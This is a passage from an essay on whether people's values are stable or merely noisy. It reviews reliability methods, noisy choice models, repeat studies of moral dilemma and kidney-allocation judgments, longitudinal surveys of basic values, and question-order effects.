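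Birnbaum ran two tests of this kind, and eight of the eighteen people failed at least one. He expected about one person to fail each test by chance. The clearest case was Subject 2, who gave the answer coded as 1 in 164 of 200 choices, or 82%, which is close to the split in the ten evenings. The total doesn't show that the share changed during the experiment, from 19 of 40 choices in the first four rounds to 145 of 160 in the other sixteen.

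Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) replied that the same data easily pass an established test of independence. They also objected that Birnbaum had devised statistics with unknown error rates, and that his results did not replicate within the same person. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, noted their important concession that methods based only on choice proportions give the wrong diagnosis in some of his hypothetical examples. It remains unclear how many of the eighteen people really changed. Even for Subject 2, getting used to the gambles is as plausible a cause as a change in what the person wanted.

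### Separating change from unreliability with three interviews

If people answer the same question twice and their answers correlate at 0.6, they may have answered unreliably or their values may have changed, and a single correlation cannot show how much each contributed. In 1969, the sociologist David Heise published a method that separates the two using only three answers from each person, provided that many people take part.

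Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, explains the method step by step. Reliability, R, is the share of the variation in people's recorded answers that comes from real differences between them. Stability, s, is the correlation between people's real positions at one interview and their real positions at another. The method treats each observed correlation, r, as a product of these:

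r₁₂ = R × s₁₂

r₂₃ = R × s₂₃

r₁₃ = R × s₁₂ × s₂₃

The numbers refer to the interviews. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities, which leaves

R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Suppose answers from neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.6. If answers from the first and third interviews also correlate at 0.6, reliability is 0.36/0.6 = 0.6 and both stabilities are 1, so people gave unreliable answers about unchanged values. If the first and third correlate at only 0.36, reliability is 1 and both stabilities are 0.6, so people gave reliable answers about changing values. At 0.45, reliability is 0.8 and both stabilities are 0.75. Converse similarly compared longer and shorter gaps between interviews when he rejected gradual change.

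In one of Valera's examples, 74 adults took a knowledge test before a three-day course on natural family planning, immediately after it, and six months later. The first two sets of scores correlated at only 0.59, which would normally suggest an unreliable test. But Heise's method gave a reliability of 0.98. By that estimate, the low correlation came almost entirely from changes in what people knew, as one would expect if some learned more from the course than others.

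The method assumes that reliability is the same at every interview. It also assumes that errors are random and unrelated to each other, so people must not remember a mistaken answer and repeat it. Finally, how people change after the second interview can depend on where they stood at that interview, but not on where they stood earlier.

David and James Wiley objected to the first assumption in 1970. Reliability depends partly on how much people differ, so if a public controversy drives them further apart, reliability will rise even though nobody answers more carefully. The Wileys proposed assuming instead that the amount of error stays constant.

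According to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, the estimates can also vary greatly from sample to sample, especially when stability is low, and minor violations of the assumption about how people change can bias them badly. In another of Valera's examples, thirty pupils answered questions about the environment, and on one of the two scales the method gave a stability above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

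The assumption about change is a particular problem for the distribution view. Suppose people report their values perfectly at every interview, and 60% of the variation between them is permanent while the other 40% comes from a passing state that is completely new each time. All three correlations will then be 0.6, and Heise's method will give a reliability of 0.6, as if people had misreported values that never changed. *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data* (Alwin, 1989) defines reliability as the consistency of measures after setting aside true change, but we cannot tell from three correlations whether a fluctuation this brief was a true change or a mistake. The method can separate lasting change from everything that does not last, which helps identify drift but does not help us choose between the error view and the distribution view.

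### Telling a misread value from a varying one

A little algebra shows why repeating one question cannot settle that choice. Let q be the chance that the person's value favours telling the friend on a given evening, and let e be the chance that they misread it. Then

P(yes) = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

On the error view, q could be 1 and e could be 0.2. On the distribution view, q could be 0.8 and e could be 0. On a mixed view, q could be 0.875 and e could be 0.1. All three give an 80% chance of yes, and if the evenings are independent, they also give the same probability to every possible sequence of answers.

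The person could also answer two questions on the same evening, first whether they would tell the friend the truth and then, an hour later and after some unrelated questions, whether they would keep it from them. If the value stays the same all evening and the person misreads it independently each time with probability e, the two answers will conflict with probability 2e(1 − e). This probability does not depend on q, so the rate of conflict can be used to estimate e alone.

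| | Both answers favour telling | Answers conflict | Both answers favour silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value, misread 20% of the time | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Value favours telling on 80% of evenings, never misread | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Value favours telling on 87.5% of evenings, misread 10% of the time | 71% | 18% | 11% |

*Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) applies the same idea to choices between gambles. It assumes that a person's true preferences can differ between blocks of trials but not within a block, so a reversal within a block is an error.

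People may match their second answer to their first to seem consistent, or a bad mood may distort both answers in the same way. In either case, a fixed value would produce the agreement that the table associates with a varying one. And if a varying value is drawn anew for each question, it will produce conflicting answers within a single evening. Consistency within an evening therefore favours the distribution view less than the table suggests.

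Another approach is to ask a question that nobody's values should leave open, such as a choice between two gambles where one is obviously better in every respect. No weighting of risks and prizes could favour the worse gamble. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, distinguish response noise, which affects the answer after a person has weighed the options, from preference noise, which affects the weighing itself. These correspond roughly to the error view and the distribution view. Preference noise alone would never lead anyone to choose the worse gamble, while standard models imply that response noise alone would lead people to choose it much more often than they do. In experiments people choose it occasionally, which suggests that both kinds of noise exist.

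For the person with the dying friend, a comparable question would be whether to break the news gently or brutally, when brutality would gain nothing. Honesty and kindness may conflict when the person decides whether to tell, but neither is a reason for brutality, so choosing it would almost certainly be a slip. Slips may be more common on the harder question of whether to tell, because people make fewer of them when one option is clearly better.

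The two kinds of noise can also combine to make the most common answer misleading. In Bhatia and Loomes's example, someone chooses between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. Their attitude to risk varies. They prefer the certain $5 on 60% of occasions, but they choose the gamble 53% of the time. This happens because their preference for the $5 is usually weak, so they often choose the gamble by mistake, whereas their preference for the gamble is sometimes strong.

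The same could happen with a value. Suppose a person mildly favours silence on six evenings out of ten and strongly favours telling on the other four. If they misread the mild preference 30% of the time and never misread the strong one, they will say they favour telling on 5.8 evenings out of ten on average. So even if a value is a distribution, the most frequent answer need not be the one the value most often supports.

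One could also check whether people retract their answers, but the timing matters. Suppose a person is asked on Wednesday whether Tuesday's answer was a mistake, and they simply consult their value again. On either view they have an 80% chance of finding a yes, so they will reject 80% of their noes and 20% of their yeses. The distribution view therefore predicts this pattern just as well, even though it looks like an admission that the noes were errors.

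Asking people immediately whether they stand by their answer is more useful. A person who misheard the question will usually notice when they see their answer, but a person who drew a no will stand by it. Their explanation also matters, because "I misunderstood" describes a slip, while "I meant it, but I see things differently now" describes a change of view. Neither check can catch someone who misreads their own value all evening.

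### Testing for stable preferences when answers are noisy

The calculations so far assume that all answers to a question are equally noisy. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when one way of asking is noisier than another. They revisit Lichtenstein and Slovic's finding that people favour safer bets when choosing and riskier ones when pricing, a pattern that seemed too one-sided to be random error. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on choosing and pricing being equally noisy, which there is no reason to assume in advance.

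Suppose a gamble is always worth exactly $10 to someone. When they name a price for it, their answers vary around $10 with a standard deviation of $2. When they choose between the gamble and a sum of money, they behave as if its worth varied around $10 with a standard deviation of $4. If the sum is $8, they will price the gamble below $8 only about 16% of the time but choose the $8 about 31% of the time, so they will look more cautious when choosing. If the sum is $12, they will price the gamble below $12 about 84% of the time but choose the $12 about 69% of the time, so they will look more cautious when pricing. Both gaps arise even though the preference is stable, because choosing is noisier than pricing and so gives percentages closer to 50%.

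If the noise is as likely to push an answer up as down, a stable preference implies only that both methods will favour the same option more than half the time, so matching percentages are the wrong thing to look for. For groups of people, this prediction requires further assumptions about how preferences vary within the group.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied both standards to 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 newer ones. When they required equal percentages, they rejected stable preferences in 67% of the earlier experiments and 55% of the newer ones. Those rates dropped to 20% and 12% when they required only that both percentages be on the same side of 50%. This looser standard accepts half of all possible pairs of percentages, so the low rejection rates are weaker evidence of stable preferences than they appear.

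The newer experiments, in which the same people chose and priced, allowed a stricter test. O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and noise both follow normal distributions, then estimated the average preference behind choices and the average behind prices. Across 84 groups of experiments, they rejected the hypothesis that the two averages were equal in 77% or 82% of them, depending on how they did the estimation. But people seemed more cautious when choosing in about half the groups and more cautious when pricing in the other half. Choices tended to look more cautious when people compared a certain sum with a two-outcome gamble, and prices looked more cautious when the gamble had three outcomes.

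O'Donoghue and colleagues stress that a rejection may mean that preferences are unstable or that an assumption about noise is wrong. There is some reason to doubt the assumptions, since a normal distribution is symmetric and the prices people gave were noticeably skewed. Still, the stricter test somewhat supports the construction view, because the method of asking seems to change the average answer. It offers much less support for the usual claim that people are more cautious when they choose. The experiments concern money, and "stable" here means the same across two methods rather than the same over time.

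But the same problem arises for values. To infer instability from differing answers, one has to say how much the answers would differ if the value were stable. Anyone who thinks a stable value would produce those differing answers has to say which answers it would not produce.

### Whether the distribution view fits any sequence of answers

Critics can object, much as Hanson did on Minds Almost Meeting, that a distribution will fit whatever a person says. The objection is correct if the distribution view claims only that some probabilities produce the answers. One could give every evening its own box, filled with "yes" tickets if the person said yes and "no" tickets if they said no. The boxes would fit any record perfectly but wouldn't help predict the next evening's answer.

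The view becomes testable once its defender says that the box stays the same and the draws are independent. Trends in the answers are then very unlikely. Suppose the first ten evenings bring eight yeses and two noes, and the next ten bring two yeses and eight noes. A fixed box would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, at most about 1.2% of the time. Very regular answers are also unlikely. Strict alternation between yes and no for twenty evenings would be strong evidence against the view, since a fixed box would produce it at most about twice in a million attempts.

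It also predicts how the frequencies of answers to different questions are related. Suppose each ticket carries a complete ranking of honesty, kindness and loyalty. If 80% of the tickets rank honesty above kindness, and 80% rank kindness above loyalty, then at least 60% must do both and therefore rank honesty above loyalty. Answers that put honesty above loyalty on only 30% of a large number of evenings would refute this version of the view, even if they showed no trend. With three values to rank, constraints of this kind exclude a third of all possible combinations of frequencies.

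In *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012) tested a model of this type, in which choices vary but every underlying ranking is consistent. They describe the model as restrictive and unusually parsimonious for the behavioural sciences, and report that people's choices fitted it. This is a good answer to the objection that such models can fit any data, but it comes from the research programme whose assumption of independent draws Birnbaum disputes.

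The charge has more force against how people use these models in practice. *What Does Structural Noise Measure?* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi, 2026) analyses investment choices from four studies and shows that the number meant to measure random variation can also absorb systematic behaviour that the model cannot describe. Suppose the person with the dying friend said no only on the two evenings when they had just visited the hospital. A model without information about visits would count both noes as spread, even though they followed a rule. So before attributing differing answers to spread, people should check whether something about the occasions predicts the answers.

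Ten evenings are also too few for most of these tests. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the chance of yes from 80% to 60% would require about eighty answers before the fall and eighty after. By then the person would probably remember their earlier answers and repeat them, so the draws would no longer be independent. A defender of the distribution view can specify in advance what would prove them wrong, but modest drift could easily go unnoticed. The same is true of the error view, because a fixed value with a constant rate of misreading also rules out trends. If a person's answers pass these tests, that is evidence against substantial drift, but it doesn't help decide whether the person is misreading a fixed value or has a varying one.

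## Asking the same moral question again

A test for modest drift can require about 160 answers to one question. Researchers who repeat moral questions usually collect between two and twenty answers from each person, and they ask about poison gas and kidney patients rather than a dying friend. Their results still show how often people contradict themselves when nothing relevant has changed, and some results help separate error, spread and drift.

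Three studies asked people to judge the same cases again within days or weeks. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing one death. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people choose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated that exercise with many more participants. Both kidney teams worried that developers train AI systems on moral judgments collected only once from each person.

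| | Sacrificial dilemmas | Kidney patients, 2024 | Kidney patients, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 288, then 241 in a third session | 19 in Study One, 52 in Study Two | 404 |
| Sessions | 2 or 3 | up to 10 | 3 to 5 |
| Usual gap | 6 to 8 days | about 1 day | about 2 days |
| Answers to each repeated question | 2 or 3 | up to 10 in Study One, up to 20 in Study Two | up to 10 |

### What a repeat study has to guard against

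The gap between sessions has to be long enough for people to forget their answers and for moods to pass. But after several years a person may have had a child or lost a parent, and their answer may have changed because their values did. A week is a reasonable compromise. The kidney teams left only a day or two, so one bad week could have affected several of a participant's sessions.

With two answers, a researcher can see only whether they match. A third helps to show whether a change lasted, and ten or more allow a rough estimate of how often a person gives each answer. But more people drop out when there are more sessions. Only 29 of the 82 people whom Boerstler and colleagues recruited for Study Two answered all 600 questions. In the larger kidney study, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed three sessions and only 132 completed all five. Those who stay may be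 more patient and careful than those who leave. If so, the results understate how much people in general change their answers.

Researchers disguise the repetition so that people think about the case again instead of recalling what they said. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong renamed the characters between sessions because they were concerned that people who recognised a dilemma might try to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The kidney teams hid six repeated pairs among sixty questions, shuffled the order of the patients' features and randomly swapped the patients between left and right. Swapping also exposes anyone who always clicks on the left-hand patient, who would look perfectly consistent if the patients never moved but seems to answer at random once they do. But the new order might itself change the answer, which would be sensitivity to order rather than spread.

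Attention checks are meant to catch people who click without reading, whose answers would look like a very wide spread. Boerstler and colleagues included some pairs in which the transplant would have shortened one patient's life, and they discarded the whole session if a participant chose that patient. Such checks can't detect someone who reads carefully but doesn't much care what happens to invented people, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that this could be a problem for studies like theirs.

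The answer format can also affect whether people give the same answer twice. On a seven-point scale, people can show how strongly they feel, or choose the midpoint if they don't favor either side. Participants in the kidney studies had to choose between two patients, so someone who thought both equally deserving could easily pick one patient one day and the other the next.

### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

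Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong presented six dilemmas. In one, a visitor to a chemical plant can divert poisonous gas from five workers into a room with one worker. In another, a surgeon can kill a patient and use the organs to save five others. Participants rated whether the person should act, from "definitely should" to "definitely should not".

A week later, about half of the ratings had changed by at least a point. On average, 14% of participants reversed their judgment of a given dilemma, moving from one side of the midpoint to the other. The rate ranged from 8% for the surgeon dilemma to 20% for the gas dilemma. Most reversals were more than slight shifts around the midpoint. They averaged more than three and a half points, and the smallest possible reversal is two.

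Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign that answers to dilemmas of this kind are unusually unsteady, even though the dilemmas set two moral concerns against each other. Ratings a week apart had an average correlation of 0.66, within the range of 0.44 to 0.82 found for other questionnaires about morality. The researchers also note that an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues found the same correlation. But the match is less close than it looks, because Helzer's team first averaged each person's answers over five dilemmas, and averages are steadier than single answers.

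Almost half of the participants (46%) never reversed. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse on each dilemma, about 41% would still have answered all six without reversing. Most of the 46% may therefore have values no more stable than those of the participants who did reverse.

The third session is more informative because it shows whether people kept their changed answers. Those who had reversed on a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing on it again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes did not generally persist, which counts against the idea that people had thought of a good reason and changed their minds permanently.

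That conclusion is a little too strong, because people who are more likely than others to reverse may still be unlikely to do so. Between the second and third sessions, 12% of judgments reversed. Combined with the odds, this suggests very roughly that a third of those who had reversed once did so again, compared with about one in eleven of the rest. If people draw their answers from a fixed box of tickets, anyone who has reversed once has drawn one yes and one no, and the two orders were equally likely. Half of these people should therefore reverse again on the third draw. If every reversal were a lasting conversion, hardly any of them should reverse again. A third lies between these two predictions, though some people will have moved to the midpoint instead, which does not count as a reversal. Most of the instability therefore looks like spread or error, but there may well be some drift.

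Participants seldom attributed any drift in their answers to reasoning. Although 46.5% said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study, only 16% said they had changed their mind as a result, and these people accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions. Neither questionnaires on open-mindedness and enjoyment of hard thinking nor a test of resisting tempting wrong answers did much to predict who would reverse.

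Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong draw several conclusions for philosophy. Many moral philosophers test their theories against judgments about particular cases, working back and forth between cases and principles until the two fit together. If the judgments change within a week for no reason, the theories rest on poor data. In applied ethics, someone who decides which patient should get the last ventilator, and who would probably decide differently a few days later, has little reason to trust the decision. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also object to intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without any supporting argument. Some defend this view by saying that the process behind these judgments is reliable even if nobody can explain why. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that a process that gives incompatible answers on different days “cannot be reliable”.

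The objection is fair, but it is worded more strongly than its numbers justify. If two answers conflict 14% of the time and each is an independent draw, then between 8% and 14% of single answers go against the person's usual one. The lower figure applies if everyone is equally inconsistent, and the higher one if a minority answer at random and the rest always answer the same way. That is too much inconsistency for deciding who gets a ventilator. It is also too much for researchers who use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not, since about one participant in seven would get a different label the next week. But for many purposes a person could deal with it by answering the question on several days and going with the majority, although this would not help someone who is consistently wrong.

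Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concede that trained philosophers, whom they did not test, might do better than their participants. They doubt it because some irrelevant influences on ordinary people's judgments also affect philosophers.

### Ten sessions of choosing between kidney patients

We can't learn much about one person's box from three answers, so the kidney studies are closer to the ten evenings example. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to take part every weekday for two weeks. In Study One, the patients differed in how many decades of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and how many serious crimes they had committed. In Study Two, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work afterwards and weight.

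Three of the repeated pairs in each study were meant to be easy. In Study Two, average response stability was about 99% on these pairs and between 86% and 88% on the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

In one of the controversial pairs, one patient would gain ten years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the other would gain twenty years, had no dependents and had waited three. Taken together, the answers split 53% to 47%, close to what coin-tossing would produce. But the average participant gave their own usual answer 86% of the time, whereas someone tossing a coin would average only about 59% over twenty answers. On the rescaled measure that gives the ten evenings a score of 0.47, these participants score about 0.66. So participants disagreed mostly with each other rather than with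 their own other answers, which a survey that asked each person once could not have shown.

Stability was higher in Study One, at 90% to 95% on the three pairs meant to be controversial. But two of those pairs turned out to be fairly easy, as 92% of answers favoured the same patient, and the study had only 19 participants. Even the 52 in Study Two are too few to treat 86% as a general fact about moral judgment, and none of them were doctors or kidney patients with something at stake.

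Two findings suggest that the remaining 12% to 14% of answers were not careless slips. First, participants almost never picked the unusual patient in the easy pairs, so they were evidently reading the screen and pressing the button they intended. Second, they took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, whereas careless clicking should be faster. On one pair, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones, and the other two pairs showed smaller differences in the same direction.

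Third, after each choice in Study Two, a window showed participants which patient they had chosen to receive the kidney and let them confirm or go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the controversial pairs. Some people probably click through such windows without thinking, but participants would still have noticed many ordinary slips. They would not have noticed a lasting misreading of their own priorities, so the error view is still consistent with these findings, but the error would lie in introspection rather than in clicking.

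Boerstler and colleagues found that participants' answers tended to be less stable when the two patients in a pair had similar priority scores. The team calculated these scores by estimating from each participant's choices how much weight the person gave to each feature, then adding up the weights for each patient. Across the controversial pairs, the correlation between the gap in scores and stability was 0.43. Thurstone's formula predicts such a link, but the finding may be circular. The team appears to have estimated the weights partly from the repeated pairs, so someone who wavered on a pair would tend to get weights that made its scores similar.

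The link is consistent with both error and spread, but Boerstler and colleagues raise a possibility close to the distribution view. A participant who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently on different days while following the same strategy. They add that the patients would care which of them was chosen.

In Study Two, each repeated pair appeared twice in every session, so the team could have used differences within a session to estimate misreading separately. But the response stability scores pool repetitions within and between sessions, so they can't be used to separate misreading from changes between sessions.

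### Comparing people with a perfectly consistent rule

Boerstler and colleagues also used the pairs they did not repeat. They trained a statistical model on each session's choices, then checked how often the models from one person's different sessions predicted the same choice of patient across every possible pair. In Study Two, the predictions matched about 80% of the time on average.

Some of this disagreement arises because sixty choices are too few to pin down how anyone decides, so people may contradict themselves less than one time in five. Even two models of the same perfectly consistent person would sometimes disagree. To find out how often, the team invented a participant who always gave the kidney to whichever patient had waited longer. If they had waited equally long, the participant chose the one with more elderly dependents, and so on through the list of features. Models of this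 participant agreed only 89% of the time. In Study One, the figures were 81% for real people and 88% for a similar rule. More than half of the apparent inconsistency would therefore have appeared even if everyone had been perfectly consistent.

Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap of seven to nine percentage points as evidence of drift, meaning that people change their way of deciding between sessions. But the same kind of gap could appear with a participant whose weights never change but who goes either way on close calls. Each session would contain a different handful of unusual choices, so the models trained on them would differ. A better comparison would be a simulated participant with fixed weights and as much spread as real people show. Without it, we can't tell whether the gap comes from error, spread or drift.

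They also report that in Study Two, models of two different participants agreed 73% of the time, so people seemed to agree with themselves only about six points more than with a stranger. But the team trained the models for comparing different people on all of a participant's sessions, and the models for self-agreement on only one session each. More data makes models steadier, so the real gap is probably wider than six points.

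### A larger study, and some evidence of drift

Keswani and colleagues described each patient by eight features and chose pairs of varying difficulty to repeat. In the easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each. Depending on the pair, 6% to 20% of answers went against the participant's usual choice, and 20% is the same split as eight yeses and two noes.

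Participants again varied more on close calls. This time the team estimated the weights only from pairs it did not repeat, which removes the circularity. People who took more features into account were less stable, and people who took longer were slightly less stable too. These results could fit either people whose answers vary because they have many competing reasons or people who make errors in a difficult calculation, but they don't look like inattention.

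Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each session, as Boerstler and colleagues had done, and measured how well the models from a person's different sessions agreed after correcting for chance. Models from sessions further apart in time tended to agree less, which suggests drift, but the effect is slight. The correlation between gap and agreement was −0.12, so the gap accounted for little more than 1% of the variation in ranked agreement. The widest gaps are also between a participant's first attempt at an unfamiliar task and a practised later one, and people can get used to a task without changing what they care about.

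To find out what was changing, Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median twice, once by how stable their repeated answers were and once by how stable their models were. Both measures were stable for 147 people and unstable for 153. Another 49 had stable answers but changing models, and 55 had changing answers but stable models.

They then measured how many features each person relied on in each session. If w₁ to w₈ are the shares of importance that a model assigns to the eight features, the measure is

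H = −(w₁ ln w₁ + w₂ ln w₂ + … + w₈ ln w₈)

H is 0 for someone who decides by a single feature and about 2.08 for someone who weighs all eight equally. It should fall from session to session if a person is simplifying their reasoning, and stay about the same if their answers are only fluctuating.

H fell in both groups with stable answers. These participants relied more and more on the feature they considered most important. This is a lasting change in one direction, so it counts as drift in how they decided, but it is less clear whether their values drifted too. Keswani and colleagues point out that tired people may ignore everything except the main consideration, but that people may also work out what matters to them by making choices. The early answers are a better guide to their values in the first case, and the later answers are in the second.

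H stayed high throughout for the 55 people whose answers changed but whose models were stable. They weighed many features in much the same way each time but still gave different answers to the same pair. This is the clearest example in the three studies of what the distribution view describes, although steady weights combined with frequent misreading would produce the same pattern.

The results for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures are harder to interpret. Their H also stayed high, while the weights they gave to particular features kept changing. Keswani and colleagues measured this change by adding up the squared differences from one session to the next, and the total rose strongly over the sessions. But a running total of squares cannot fall, and it would rise even if a person's weights only fluctuated around a fixed point, so the rise is not evidence that the weights moved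 away from where they started.

The team got better evidence by training a model on one session and testing it on the participant's later choices. For this group, the model's error rate rose with distance from the training session in three of the four tests. If a person's answers came from a fixed distribution, the model should predict distant choices as well as near ones, so some of these people probably did drift. They also answered faster than the 55 people whose models stayed stable, which suggests that some of their answers were less considered.

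After the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced their choices. Those with the most stable answers gave the least accurate ratings, because they said they had considered several features when their choices depended on very few. The difference between groups was only borderline statistically significant, but someone can answer a question the same way every time and still be mistaken about why.

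Keswani and colleagues admit that choices alone do not show why a particular person changed. Their groups reflect patterns more common in some people than in others. A participant whose reasoning became simpler, for example, may have grown tired, wiser, or both.

### Basic values over years

Many of the changes people mean when they call values unstable take longer than two weeks. For longer periods, the best evidence concerns the basic values that psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified. He lists ten, including benevolence, security, achievement and stimulation, and arranges them in a circle with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. In surveys of these values, people report how much each one matters in their lives, but not which should take priority in a particular case. Someone could therefore rank benevolence highly for decades and still change their answer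 about a dying friend from one evening to the next.

In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. They measured how well people kept their positions relative to one another on each value. The correlations averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 between the first survey and the last.

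Converse's comparison of longer and shorter gaps suggests that the low correlation of 0.53 over a short gap is due more to error and spread than to lasting change. Lasting change alone would reduce the correlation to about 0.02 over the six intervals, while error and spread alone would leave it at 0.53. The observed figure is 0.44, which is much closer to the second prediction.

If reliability is constant and people's real positions shift at a steady rate, the two averages give rough estimates of 0.55 for reliability and 0.8 for the correlation between people's real positions in 2008 and in 2020. On these assumptions, people's values changed over the twelve years, but most of the difference between two neighbouring surveys came from something that did not last. The source could be error, spread or the questionnaire itself, which used a single item, "an exciting life", to measure stimulation.

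Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, with 0.48 for Millennials and 0.64 for baby boomers. These figures make people's values look a little more stable than they were, since almost everyone in the Netherlands puts benevolence well above stimulation, and even two strangers' rankings would be somewhat alike.

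Changes in group averages are the strongest evidence of drift. Random errors and random draws raise some people's scores and lower others', so they largely cancel in a large group. Over the twelve years, Millennials came to care less about stimulation and power and more about security, benevolence and several other values. Hedonism, achievement and conformity did not shift in any generation. The oldest people changed least. But Leijen and colleagues analyzed only people who had answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of those who began, and this group included only 106 Millennials.

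A German study, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), found similar changes over a longer time. It analysed 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years and 19,566 members of the general population over 26. In both panels, all the values measured kept changing until about age 40. People came to care more about others and about security and tradition, and less about power and success. The panels differed on openness to change, which fell steadily in the general population but followed a curve among the activists.

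This is good evidence of drift, though some of the change may be in people's circumstances rather than in their values. In the general population, the measure of security and tradition included how important people found having children. A 25-year-old wondering whether to start a family and a 45-year-old with teenagers may understand that question quite differently.

Smallenbroek and colleagues also describe an Australian study by Anat Bardi and others in which correlations over two years ranged from 0.26 for power to 0.58 for self-direction. With only two surveys, nobody can say how much people's values drifted, but the range shows that some of a person's values may be more stable than others.

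In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) examined that unevenness in 2,875 Australian adults. They showed people sets of five values, asked which was most important and which was least important, and repeated the survey two years later. People were fairly consistent within a session. In the first survey, 92% chose at least one value as most important at least four of the five times it appeared, while only about 13% would do so by choosing at random.

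Over the two years, values that people ranked as more important tended to stay more stable, whereas a strong personality trait was generally no more stable than a weak one. Values and traits may therefore vary in different ways, which is a reason for caution about using Fleeson's finding on traits as a model for values. The link between importance and stability also makes a low average correlation less alarming, because much of the movement may come from the values a person ranks low. Two surveys cannot show whether the movement was drift, spread or error. The 2,875 people who stayed were a minority of the 7,453 who took the first survey, and they were older than those who left. Since older people's values changed less in the Dutch panel, the Australian results probably make values look somewhat steadier than they are.

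## Checking whether the setting or the introspection changed the answer

Researchers who repeat a moral question try to keep the setting the same, so they can easily miss people whose answers depend on the setting. Suppose the person with the dying friend always says yes to "Would I be honest with them?" and always says no to "Would I take away their peace of mind?" A researcher who used either wording alone would record perfect response stability.

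This person's answers don't drift over time or vary under either wording. Whether they say yes or no depends only on which wording they are given. The Experimental Philosophy Blog makes a related point about intuitions. Someone can find three claims obviously true without noticing that they contradict one another, and each intuition may be perfectly stable.

A tally of yeses and noes cannot separate this kind of sensitivity from spread. Let w be the share of evenings on which the person meets a given wording, q the chance of yes under that wording, and p the overall chance of yes. Adding up over the wordings,

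p(1 − p) = Σ w q(1 − q) + Σ w (q − p)²

The left side is the total variation in the answers, which is 0.16 when p is 0.8. The first sum is the variation that remains under a fixed wording, and the second is the variation due to the wording. If the person gets two wordings equally often and says yes 90% of the time to one and 70% of the time to the other, the wording accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.16. If they said yes on all eight evenings with one wording and no on both evenings with the other, the wording accounts for all of it, even though the tally could be eight to two in both cases.

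### Communist and American reporters

In 1948, pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters who would send news back to their own countries, and whether a communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters. They varied which question came first. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) gives the results for the question about communist reporters, and *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* adds those for the question about American reporters.

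| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Communist reporters should be free to work in the United States | 37% | 73% |
| American reporters should be free to work in the Soviet Union | 90% | 66% |

Spread cannot explain these gaps. If the order had no effect on anyone's box, the two groups should have given about the same percentages.

The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness: people who have just claimed a right for their own side's reporters see that fairness requires the same for the other side's. The question order may have reminded them of this relevant consideration, but fairness requires only that the two answers match. People who were asked first about communist reporters often refused to admit them, and support for American reporters then dropped by 24 points. The norm made people's answers consistent, but the arbitrary order of the questions strongly influenced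 whether they accepted both groups of reporters or neither.

The same question order can therefore push two people's later answers in opposite directions, depending on how each answered the first question. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) examines such effects. Averaging over everyone can hide them because they partly cancel out.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the reporters experiment in 1980 and found a considerably smaller effect. Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues tested two other order effects with 25,640 people in twelve countries. One was on support for letting businesses make political contributions, which in 1947 had risen from 14% to 24% when the question followed one about labour unions. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, Stark and colleagues found rises of only about four to six points.

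The other effect has held up better in later research. In 1979, 61% of Americans said abortion should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children, but only 48% said so when the question followed one about a serious defect in the baby. Stark and colleagues found a drop of about 10 points in their main American sample and about 21 points in each of their two German samples, but none in Japan.

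After a question about birth defects, some of these people may have assumed that the second question was about a woman with no such worry. If so, they were answering a different question, and the change in their answers would not be evidence about their values. George Bishop and colleagues checked this by asking people why they favoured or opposed abortion for the married woman, and nobody mentioned birth defects. That is evidence against this explanation, provided that people can tell what influenced them.

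### How far framing moves moral judgments

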